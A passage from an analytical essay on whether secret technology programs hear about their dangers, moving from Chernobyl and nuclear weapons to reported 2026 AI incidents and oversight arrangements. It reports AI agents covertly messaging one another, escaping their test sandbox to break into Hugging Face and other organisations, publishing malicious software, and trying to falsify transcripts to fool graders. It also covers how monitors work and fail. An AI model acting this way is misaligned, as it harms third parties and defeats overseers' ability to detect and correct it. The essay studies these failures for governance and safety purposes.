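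Outsiders also raise alarms about things that are safe. Suppose one secret project in 200 has a serious flaw, and good outside critics raise the alarm over 90% of the flawed projects and only 5% of the sound ones. About 92% of their alarms will be false, because sound projects far outnumber flawed ones. A leader who receives such an alarm in private can spend a week checking it, but if he reads it in a newspaper, he may have to defend or stop a sound project before anyone has checked.

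False alarms also make people slower to believe true ones. In 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying a poison, "yellow rain", for use against villagers in South-East Asia. Meselson and others examined samples and concluded that the yellow spots were bee droppings. The American government never withdrew the charge, but many scientists stopped believing it. The episode gave some of them good reason to doubt its accusation over Sverdlovsk as well, although that one was correct.

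Soviet officials mentioned panic more often than any other drawback of openness. At the July 1986 Politburo meeting, Yegor Ligachev listed preventing panic among the leadership's successes. Openness does not guarantee calm. A Swedish report on the fallout, included in Savranskaya's collection, admits that the public was not always satisfied "in spite of complete openness". The figures changed as new measurements arrived, the units were confusing, and in the early days people did not fully trust the conclusions.

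But secrecy did not keep people any calmer. A CIA assessment of opinion after the accident found that official reassurance had not silenced rumours about health, and that many people in the European part of the Soviet Union apparently believed they were in danger. Such rumours predated the accident. In 1982, according to Nahaylo, the newspaper *Trud* printed a letter from a foreman building the Smolensk nuclear plant, who said that people nearby had stopped buying local fruit and vegetables because of absurd stories about the danger, and asked whether the experts could be a little more forthcoming.

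The most serious objection to openness is that it gives secrets to rivals. The usual reply is that rivals often have them already, and the standard example is the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb before anyone had tested it, and the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, was close to a copy. When President Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that America had a powerful new weapon, Stalin was not surprised. Truman had learned the full story only in April, after Roosevelt's death made him president, so Soviet leaders had known more about the bomb than he did as vice president.

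A halt in publication can even reveal a secret program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and that the best-known researchers had stopped publishing altogether. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so.

The example proves less than people want it to. Germany had no spy like Fuchs at Los Alamos. In August 1945 the British were holding ten German nuclear scientists in a country house with hidden microphones, and the recordings show that the scientists at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. Secrecy had worked against Germany, the enemy the project was built to beat, but not against the Soviet Union, an ally. While a program is running, its managers can seldom be sure whether their own rivals know as little as Germany did or as much as the Soviet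 Union did.

The danger of a leak also depends on what kind of secret gets out. Fuchs gave away a design, which a rival can build from. Most of the secrets in the cases above were faults: control rods that raised a reactor's power, a laboratory that leaked, a missile that might go off in a fire. A rival can't build anything from those, though he might learn which mistakes to avoid, and a saboteur could have used the missile's fault.

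## What changes when the secret technology is AI

A fault in an AI system is harder to discuss openly than a fault in a reactor, because the fault may be a skill that someone else wants. A model that breaks out of its test environment and into another company's computers is a safety problem for its developer, but a spy agency would want to have it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that details of a model's safeguards could help attackers or a misbehaving model get around them. The managers of a secret AI program therefore have a better excuse than the RBMK's designers had for telling hardly anyone about an alarm.

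The newest models also spend months visible only to the developer's staff. Stix and colleagues found that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release, and a speech-generating system called Voice Engine for more than a year. They expect companies to take less care with internal models, because companies test products partly to protect their reputation with customers, and internal tools have no customers. Developers may then learn what a model can do mainly by using it. In 2025 this was largely inference, since companies published so little about internal use. A year later, an accident caused mainly by a model that OpenAI never meant to release showed in some detail how news of a danger spreads inside an AI company.

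### From an odd log to a break-in

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own. These agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, and OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to see what they could do. It meant to keep them from using the internet or contacting one another. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates when its own people noticed things going wrong.

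In May, agents in training started using an internal store of software packages as a message board, leaving notes there for one another. Around 26 May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym, recognised that the agents were passing messages, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the package store, and staff who investigated the next day found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They closed the holes they had found, reported them to the software's maker and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet by another route the following day, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face.

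According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise on 5 and 6 July that the message board existed or why it mattered. One team had seen it six weeks earlier, and the on-call staff had known about it for more than a week. The news had passed the first step, and perhaps the second, but stopped a level or two below the people who could have halted the tests.

Fear doesn't seem to explain this. OpenAI says the behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories for safety and security incidents, and the staff treated it as a network fault and repaired the network. The case resembles that of the two engineers with the sticking valve and the cold operating plan more than that of the officials of J. Prefecture. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.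 OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

There was also very little time. Andropov's warning took two months to reach Moscow from the building site and another thirty days to get an answer, a delay that was tolerable when the problem was crooked columns. OpenAI's agents took four days from the restart of the tests to the break-in. The RBMK's designers had more than two years between measuring the rod effect and the explosion, and the reactor stayed the same throughout. An AI developer changes its models every few months, so a leader may receive an accurate report about a model that staff have already replaced with a stronger one.

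OpenAI has since changed its rules. Its monitors should now notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and if the teams on call can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work. Staff now need a reason to continue, whereas in June the test went on by default. This is an improvement, and pausing an experiment costs far less than shutting down a power station. Whether it lasts will depend on how many false alarms there are, because staff who have repeatedly paused harmless experiments may become quick to dismiss new alarms.

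### Records that nobody had read

AI developers have a great advantage over the reactor industry because they can record everything an agent does, often including the reasoning it writes out as it works, and search that record months later.

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, which led Anthropic to begin checking two days later whether anything similar had happened in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The company found suspicious runs on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, covering six runs, in which models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts had wrongly told the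 models that they had no internet access, because Anthropic and the contractor that ran the test environment had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months, and finding it took a day. There was no report for anyone to soften or be afraid to give a boss. Dimitrov's distinction between raw data and intelligence applies here, because the records became useful only when somebody examined them with a question in mind, prompted by a competitor's announcement. In a letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a guess, and a later review might have found them. But Anthropic agrees that monitoring the logs as the tests ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

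Automated monitoring is meant to raise such questions continuously. OpenAI claims that its present system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company was checking the system against an incident whose details it already knew. The harder test will be misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for, like the message board in May. A faster alert also would not have helped much on 27 June, when the alert worked but staff let the test continue.

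The records can also be wrong. The agents at OpenAI researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, apparently because they expected the test's automatic scorer to read them. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two statements may refer to different records, but a leader who relied on such logs would want somebody to find out whether they do.

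The amount of material is a larger difficulty. METR had some 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so it left much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The monitoring systems need checking too. According to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR, who needed Anthropic's permission for access, spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal system for monitoring agents and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about.

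### Fewer people to notice

Dozens of workers at Chernobyl saw the bad concrete. A secret AI program may have far fewer witnesses, partly because access is restricted for security and partly because AI systems are taking over work that people used to do.

Stix and colleagues expect that AI systems will soon write most of the code that trains their successors, faster than people can review it. There are already signs of this. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its staff became four times as productive, on average, with a model called Mythos Preview. Suppose a team can read 1,000 changes to its training code each week and used to write about that many. If the team now produces 4,000, three-quarters go unread. If AI systems working on their own produce 50,000, any particular dangerous change has a 2% chance of being read by a person, and otherwise no employee will know to worry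 about it.

Another AI system can read the rest. It doesn't tire, and it has no promotion to lose, so the official's condition for reporting (q × C > R) doesn't apply to it. Managers couldn't dismiss it, but they could retrain it. If the reviewer comes from the same family of models as the system it reviews, it may also miss the same things, and the leader has the same problem as with the fifty engineers who all relied on one calculation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asks whether an AI should report its own developers to the government or the public if they seem to have become corrupt, and leaves the question open.

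A secret AI program can still have many witnesses. Anthropic has said that staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of development, and several hundred people using a system every day will run into oddities that a test team would miss. But limiting who may use the model or see its test results, to protect it from spies, also removes people who might have noticed a fault.

### A model that may behave differently when watched

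An AI system, unlike a physical hazard, may try to avoid detection. Kokotajlo distinguishes failures where the system tries to stop people from noticing and correcting the fault from failures where it does not. Ordinary testing handles the second kind well. He thinks a single failure of the first kind could be catastrophic in a very capable system that already has wide access to a company's computers.

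The evidence for the first kind is still partial. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the automatic graders, but the company found little sign that they had also tried to deceive human reviewers. Anthropic's case is more troubling for anyone who relies on pre-release tests. In a later assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Misalignment means that a model pursues something its developers did not intend. The company has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but it still finds the most worrying behaviour hard to identify before release.

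The Claude model Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for part of its test. It planned to publish a malicious software package, and it noted in its written reasoning that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that its surroundings were staged, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which was correct. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real machines. A second model, Opus 4.7, recognised in its reasoning that the company it was attacking was real and continued anyway. A third stopped once it worked out that its target was real. As Anthropic points out, these were separate incidents and not a controlled comparison, so they don't prove that newer models behave better.

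If a model's behaviour depends on the situation it infers it is in, a good test result gives a leader evidence only about how it behaves in the situation it inferred during the test. This weakens the fourth step, the independent check. The foreign scientists at Sverdlovsk were honest, but their findings gave little reason to lower any estimate of the danger, because the Soviet authorities chose what they saw. An honest examiner of an AI model may be in no better position if the model's fault appears only outside the examination. The examiner would then also need records of the model's ordinary work, which a secret program would be most reluctant to hand over.

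### Whether anything escapes like fallout

Outsiders knew about Chernobyl within two days because the wind carried radioactive material to them. An AI model leaves evidence outside its developer only if it acts on other people's computers or someone releases its output.

Hugging Face noticed the July break-in itself, using monitoring software that relied partly on AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported more than 17,000 recorded events by "an autonomous AI agent system". The company informed law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the attack. Chernobyl's fallout had been far easier to trace to its source. Hugging Face's records contained the address of an OpenAI server, but nobody connected the address to the break-in until 20 July, when OpenAI called about stolen passwords it had found in files its agents had saved. Hugging Face had already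 cancelled two of the passwords.

OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a worried customer asking whether the attackers had taken any of its data. On 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, OpenAI's own security tool raised the alert that led to the discovery that its models were behind the breach, though its staff at first saw no link with Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the public explanation came five days after Hugging Face announced the breach. The managers of a secret program could have made the same discovery on 20 July without telling Hugging Face. The police might or might not have eventually traced the server address to them.

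Other traces were weaker still. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations, and the two that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. The public registry that carried the booby-trapped package automatically removed it as malware, without learning where it came from. If a model didn't break into anything, but gave its developers subtly bad research advice or wrote a flaw into its successor, outsiders would see no trace. Satellite photographs of a data centre can show that somebody is running a large AI program, but not whether its newest model is safe.

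### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Kokotajlo, who now runs a forecasting group, combines several of these points in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI he means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guesses that the public now learns of a new capability three to nine months after it exists. He expects companies to hide AGI for longer while they use it to speed up their own research, because they will fear public anger, competitors who race harder and officials who might shut them down.

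In Kokotajlo's scenario, a few dozen people work out whether the system can be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials reads their reports. The company tells the president early, because a president who learns of the project from a whistleblower might close it, while one who already knows the secret will consider the whistleblower a traitor. The president can't judge the safety evidence himself and won't bring in many experts, since each of them might leak. Meanwhile, China's government will probably learn about the project through spying and hacking, as Stalin learned about the Manhattan Project when Congress did not know. Kokotajlo concludes that the most likely result is a misaligned system that the small group believes is safe.

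He says he isn't confident in this. His guesses for the different kinds of misalignment add up to 95% and refer to a type 0 and a type 6 that aren't on his list. His numbers therefore deserve little weight, and the argument depends on its three main claims.

The claim about numbers is partly right. Three physicists were enough to show that a bomb would not ignite the air, but they could calculate the answer. Kokotajlo points out that nobody has laws of cognition from which to predict what goals a training process will produce, and that rockets still explode even though engineers know the physics well. When nobody can calculate the answer, additional examiners with different ideas are more useful. However, a small group can also be better at passing on bad news. In the OpenAI case, one team's observation never reached another team's leaders. In a group of thirty, the person who saw the message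 board would probably have talked to the person who could stop the tests. A small group can also leak. If each person has a one in fifty chance of going public, as assumed earlier, there is about a 55% chance of a leak when 40 people know of a danger. But 40 people may know the system while only five know about the flaw, which lowers the chance to about 10%.

Whoever briefs a president first has a large advantage, even if the president is neither angry nor corrupt. Suppose that a whistleblower comes forward 40% of the time when a project is really dangerous and 5% of the time when it is not, perhaps because of a grudge. A president who thinks there is a 10% chance of danger should raise his estimate to 47% when he hears from one. If the company's briefings have already persuaded him that the chance is only 1%, the same whistleblower raises it to about 7%, and he can dismiss her in good conscience.

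Still, presidents differ, and one who inherits the project has less reason to defend it than the one who approved it, though he will depend on the same people to explain it to him. If the danger threatens everyone, a president also has a selfish reason to listen, as Compton did. Kokotajlo adds that probably no other part of the American government could stop the project without the president's approval. In 1990 Congress helped get unsafe missiles off bombers by appointing its own physicists, but it knew the missiles existed, and it may not know about a secret AI project.

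The claim that rivals know anyway is the weakest, because the essay supports it mainly with the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from Germany but not from the Soviet Union. A foreign intelligence service has better means of finding out than a hacked company does, but Hugging Face had thousands of records of an OpenAI model at work and could not tell whose model it was. If a rival does know, Kokotajlo is right that secrecy mostly hides the danger from people who could help. If it doesn't, publishing what the newest system can do may tell it something valuable.

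He once believed that openness would make competitors race harder, but changed his mind because he thinks they are already racing as hard as they can. Nobody has tested that. The events of July are evidence only that news of a fault can make a competitor more careful within two days. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had published. If both programs had been secret, OpenAI would still have had its accident, and nobody would have read Anthropic's records.

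### Who found what in 2026

The table lists four incidents for which the companies or evaluators have given dates.

| Incident | Who noticed first | When | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board among OpenAI's agents | An OpenAI team | Around 26 May | August |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | By 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's part, 21 July |
| Claude models in three organisations' systems, from April | Anthropic | 23–24 July | 30 July |
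| Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in a British test | UK AI Security Institute | By 4 August | 4 August |

Insiders noticed first in two of the four cases. In one, the news did not reach the right leaders in time, and in the other, the insiders looked because of something an outsider had published. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the fourth case was separate from the three break-ins. The institute, a government body, had deliberately given the model internet access in its own test, and the model did things on the live internet that it had no permission to do.

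Another OpenAI case took longer. On 18 June one of the company's agents entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this at least six weeks later, in August, and told the Australian government at least ten days after that, on 10 September.

Four or five incidents are a small sample, and we know about them because they became public. Internal warnings that worked are harder to see, but some are known. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after its own staff saw incidents. According to press reports in September, it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests. Shelving a flagship product costs a company a great deal, and no victim had to complain first. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks,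 and that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks.

Anthropic also published bad news that outsiders could hardly have found. Its risk report of 14 August revealed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The report also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not covered a large body of contractors' conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious item in the document, though most coverage had led with something else. An internal channel did get the news into the company's own publications, but only after the safeguard had been missing for eleven months.

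These examples show leaders acting on internal information to their own disadvantage, which the Soviet ministries seldom did. They don't show what the same leaders would do in a secret program, because both companies were already under considerable outside scrutiny. Hugging Face had called the police, members of Congress were writing letters, and the British institute was running its own tests. California requires developers to send the state a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. By September the two companies also knew that another accident would be front-page news. In the official's sum, q was high. Without this scrutiny, an engineer who wants to delay a product would have a weaker case to put to her chief executive.

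The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack also shows how much outsiders depended on the company. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back after they questioned how it had assembled the data, and again after they pointed out that the data were incomplete. On the last visit, they corrected at least one of their own mistakes. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates they could study and could remove any non-public information from what they published. The three wrote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some of their drafting, though they stood by their conclusions.

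The independent firms established a great deal about the agents. About 1,200 of them had joined the main message board, and some 700 took part in the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test's scorer worked. But the firms' remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, and they focused on events after 7 July. So the best evidence on whether internal channels work is what the team did after 26 May and why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, and that evidence comes only from OpenAI. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company had still not disclosed everything when the reports came out on 26 August.

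METR has since asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the findings. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. If that count is close to complete, the table includes only the cases that involved a victim, a government tester or a worried competitor.

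### Chinese laboratories and state programs

These incidents all involved American companies, so they can't show how a Chinese laboratory would treat a similar warning. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping did call for systems to monitor AI risks, give early warning of them and respond to emergencies. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments in December 2024. Since November 2025, national rules have required organisations that run computer networks to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours.

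A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall under those rules, once somebody had recognised it. An engineer's suspicion that a model behaves better in tests than in actual use would not, because nothing has yet happened to report. The rules and commitments describe what companies ought to do, but they are not evidence that a worried engineer's memo reaches the head of her laboratory, let alone the Politburo. They also provide no information about military programs. China's disease-reporting system also had clear rules, but officials in Wuhan got around them.

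Outsiders can examine Chinese AI more easily than American AI in one respect. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anybody can run and test the models without asking permission. Hugging Face used one of these models, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack in July, after safety filters on leading commercial models had stopped them from processing the attackers' commands. This is outside scrutiny as defined here, but it covers only the versions a company chooses to release, and a laboratory building a model for the army would release none.

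## Arrangements between full secrecy and full openness

A laboratory that publishes nothing can still let in a few outsiders or give its staff a complaint channel that its director doesn't control. Governments and companies have tried several such arrangements, mostly in nuclear weapons, nuclear power and finance, and AI companies began to copy some of them in the autumn of 2026. All of them require more people to keep the secret. They differ in which of the five steps they repair, and a hostile leader can shut down some arrangements much more easily than others.

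### Reviewers with their own budget

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to watch over the plants and laboratories where the Department of Energy makes nuclear weapons. The board's experts hold security clearances and can visit the sites, but Congress funds them directly, so the department can't cut their pay. They cannot give orders, but they send recommendations to the energy secretary, who must publicly accept or reject each one. They also write to the president if they see an imminent or severe threat.

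This repairs the fourth step, the independent check. It helps a little with the fifth, because a secretary who rejects a warning leaves a signed refusal. He can still hamper the board by controlling what it sees. In 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed the board's access to documents and buildings, and Congress had to pass a law the next year to spell out the board's rights. A president can also leave the board's seats empty.

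Reviewers whose role is not set in law are easier to drop. JASON, a group of academic scientists with security clearances, began advising the Pentagon in 1960. A Pentagon office ended its contract in 2019, though another agency then took the group on. The three physicists who examined nuclear weapons safety for Congress in 1990 had plenty of access, but only for one inquiry.

### A rival paid to find faults

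A rival laboratory already has the experts and the clearances to review secret work, and it isn't inclined to go easy on a competitor. The United States set up its second nuclear weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos, and the two now review each other's weapons. A 2002 law requires the directors of both laboratories and of Sandia to assess every year whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and to use "red teams" of experts who try to prove the assessment wrong. The cabinet secretaries who receive the directors' reports must pass them to the president unchanged. Few other laws deal so directly with officials filtering reports, though this one can't stop a director from softening his own report before signing it.

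Rivals may compete over the wrong thing. The Soviet Union founded a second weapons laboratory in 1955, and in 1962 each laboratory had a similar large bomb ready to test. Sakharov thought the fallout from the second test would kill people for nothing and tried to have only one bomb exploded, but both were tested.

Rival laboratories that review each other's work may also go easy on each other. Suppose a laboratory earns 1 unit for each confirmed fault in its rival's work, but the rival reviews it next year and will answer a harsh report with one that costs the laboratory 3 units. The laboratory does better to report nothing serious. Whoever pays for the reviews has to offer more than 3 units or hire a reviewer who will never be reviewed in turn.

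After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams that include engineers from other companies to inspect each plant. The institute keeps the results confidential, but according to the political scientist Joseph Rees, it reveals the grades to a room full of chief executives. The industry's insurer also takes them into account. A bad grade is embarrassing even though the public never hears of it. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, though, the institute criticised the managers for years with little effect. The plant closed only in March 1987, when the public regulator ordered it to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

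OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. Companies would be much less willing to hand a competitor a secret model. A government that merged all its AI work into one project would have no rival to hire, unless it funded a second team solely to look for faults.

### Dissent inside a government AI project

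*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to propose how such a merged American project might be run safely. It takes no position on whether the government should create one.

She would have the technical teams report to the project's leaders on a fixed schedule, whenever the computing effort behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a prepared list. Engineers need less courage to file a report that is due anyway, and leaders can notice if one is missing. For emergencies she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that has carried urgent intelligence to the president since 1959. In its first year it cut the time for such messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In the 1970s, the only period for which much is known about the system,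 the National Security Agency sent each message to all its recipients at the same time. An alarm sent this way keeps its caveats because nobody rewrites it on the way up.

Slower disagreements would go to a dissent channel. Many agencies have one, but some only ensure that leaders hear the objection, while others require leaders to resolve it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the stronger version, modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. There, a panel of three, ideally experts from outside the objector's chain of command, decides the case, and the objector can appeal. A surrogate can argue for the objector to keep them anonymous, but anonymity will protect them less if only five people could have known about the fault.

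Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run at once, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Longer pauses would need the approval of increasingly senior people, and a board of technical experts would decide whether to resume. Before a model passed certain points, such as its first internal use, its developers would have to convince a large majority of the board that it was safe. Such a rule might have helped OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026, who had an alert but let the test run. A saboteur could also use the rule, but Hastings-Woodhouse answers that one person can stop the work only briefly. She also offers a weaker version in which staff request a pause and a separate team quickly reviews the request.

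The design is weakest at protecting the engineer from her own employer. The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints, says it is "untested" whether existing law protects people who use dissent channels. Contractors are protected if they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but a worry about what a model might do next year may be neither substantial nor specific. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. She also notes that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using existing channels.

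Her board would get its authority from Congress, so a president couldn't simply overrule it. He could try to fill it with loyal members or dismiss uncooperative ones, and American courts have long disputed how far presidents may do that. For the dissent panel, she suggests members of the project's own audit team, who would be independent of the engineer's manager but have the same ultimate boss.

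### What the law protects

Private companies are subject to a more specific law, at least in California. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, identified whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and public information as the main ways to learn what AI companies are doing. The state then passed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026.

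SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents at developers of the most advanced models. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to address the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken this law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove that it would have treated her the same way regardless.

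Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel. Each month they must tell the person who made a report what the investigation has done, and each quarter they must pass the reports to the company's officers and directors. The monthly update is useful because an engineer whose warning has been ignored will soon know it and can then go to the attorney general, who has shown that he is willing to sue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, claiming that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

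Whistleblower protections have large gaps for anyone in a secret program. SB 53 covers risk staff, so a programmer who notices something odd in a log may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of illegal acts, but a dangerous model may not be illegal. Neither law protects someone who calls a newspaper. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would not protect an engineer in a government laboratory.

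A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect AI workers across the country, including contractors, whether they report concerns to a regulator, Congress or their own managers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, but Congress had not passed it when California's law took effect.

Since 1998, staff of the intelligence agencies have been able to send urgent concerns to Congress through an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether a concern is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the inspector general Michael Atkinson found credible a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, but the acting head of the intelligence agencies did not pass it on. Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents.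 Under pressure from Congress and the press, the administration released it within weeks. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. The route worked in this case despite a hostile leader because Atkinson could reveal that a warning existed and other people were free to ask about it, but his dismissal may deter his successors from doing the same.

### Do people go to their managers first?

Staff who have a legal way to report outside may still use the internal channel first, though companies often fear they won't. The best-known evidence comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets and pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties in large cases. According to its 2021 report to Congress, more than three-quarters of the insiders who had won awards had first raised the matter inside the company, or knew that their superiors were already aware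 of it. This figure covers only people whose tips succeeded. But it also leaves out employees whose managers fixed the problem, so the share of all worried employees who try their managers first may be even higher.

What the managers do next therefore matters, and the evidence on this is poor. In surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, about one in five people who reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation in 2013, and nearly four in five said so in 2020. Workplaces are unlikely to have changed that much in seven years, so the surveys probably measured different things. Even the lower figure is high enough to make a cautious person hesitate to report misconduct.

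The law can give people who report internally less protection than those who go to a regulator. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled against Paul Somers, who had lost his job after reporting suspected violations to senior managers. The stronger of the two federal laws that might have helped him protected only people who had gone to the SEC, and he had reported only within his company. SB 53 and Grassley's bill avoid this mistake by protecting internal reports too.

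Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign exit agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them. The next month, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked in an open letter for a way to raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts.

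In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees on the grounds that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had dealt with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. This is only his account, but staff who are unsure why three colleagues lost their jobs will probably raise their estimate of R, what they would lose by reporting, just as Sakharov's colleagues could after hearing Khrushchev.

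### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators are supposed to see a model while the company is still training and using it, which would put independent people at the first step as well as the fourth.

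In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give evaluators access like an employee's and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed sources, reported that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October, and that one idea under discussion was for company staff to watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its talks.

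Anthropic has given six people from METR, an outside evaluator, company laptops, an office and access to roughly the same systems as its own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

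OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce, a research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will work mainly for the company's researchers.

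In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of what Altman had promised. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. Apollo may talk freely only with staff OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI if anyone else approaches its team with something substantial. OpenAI says assessors can ask it to approve more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

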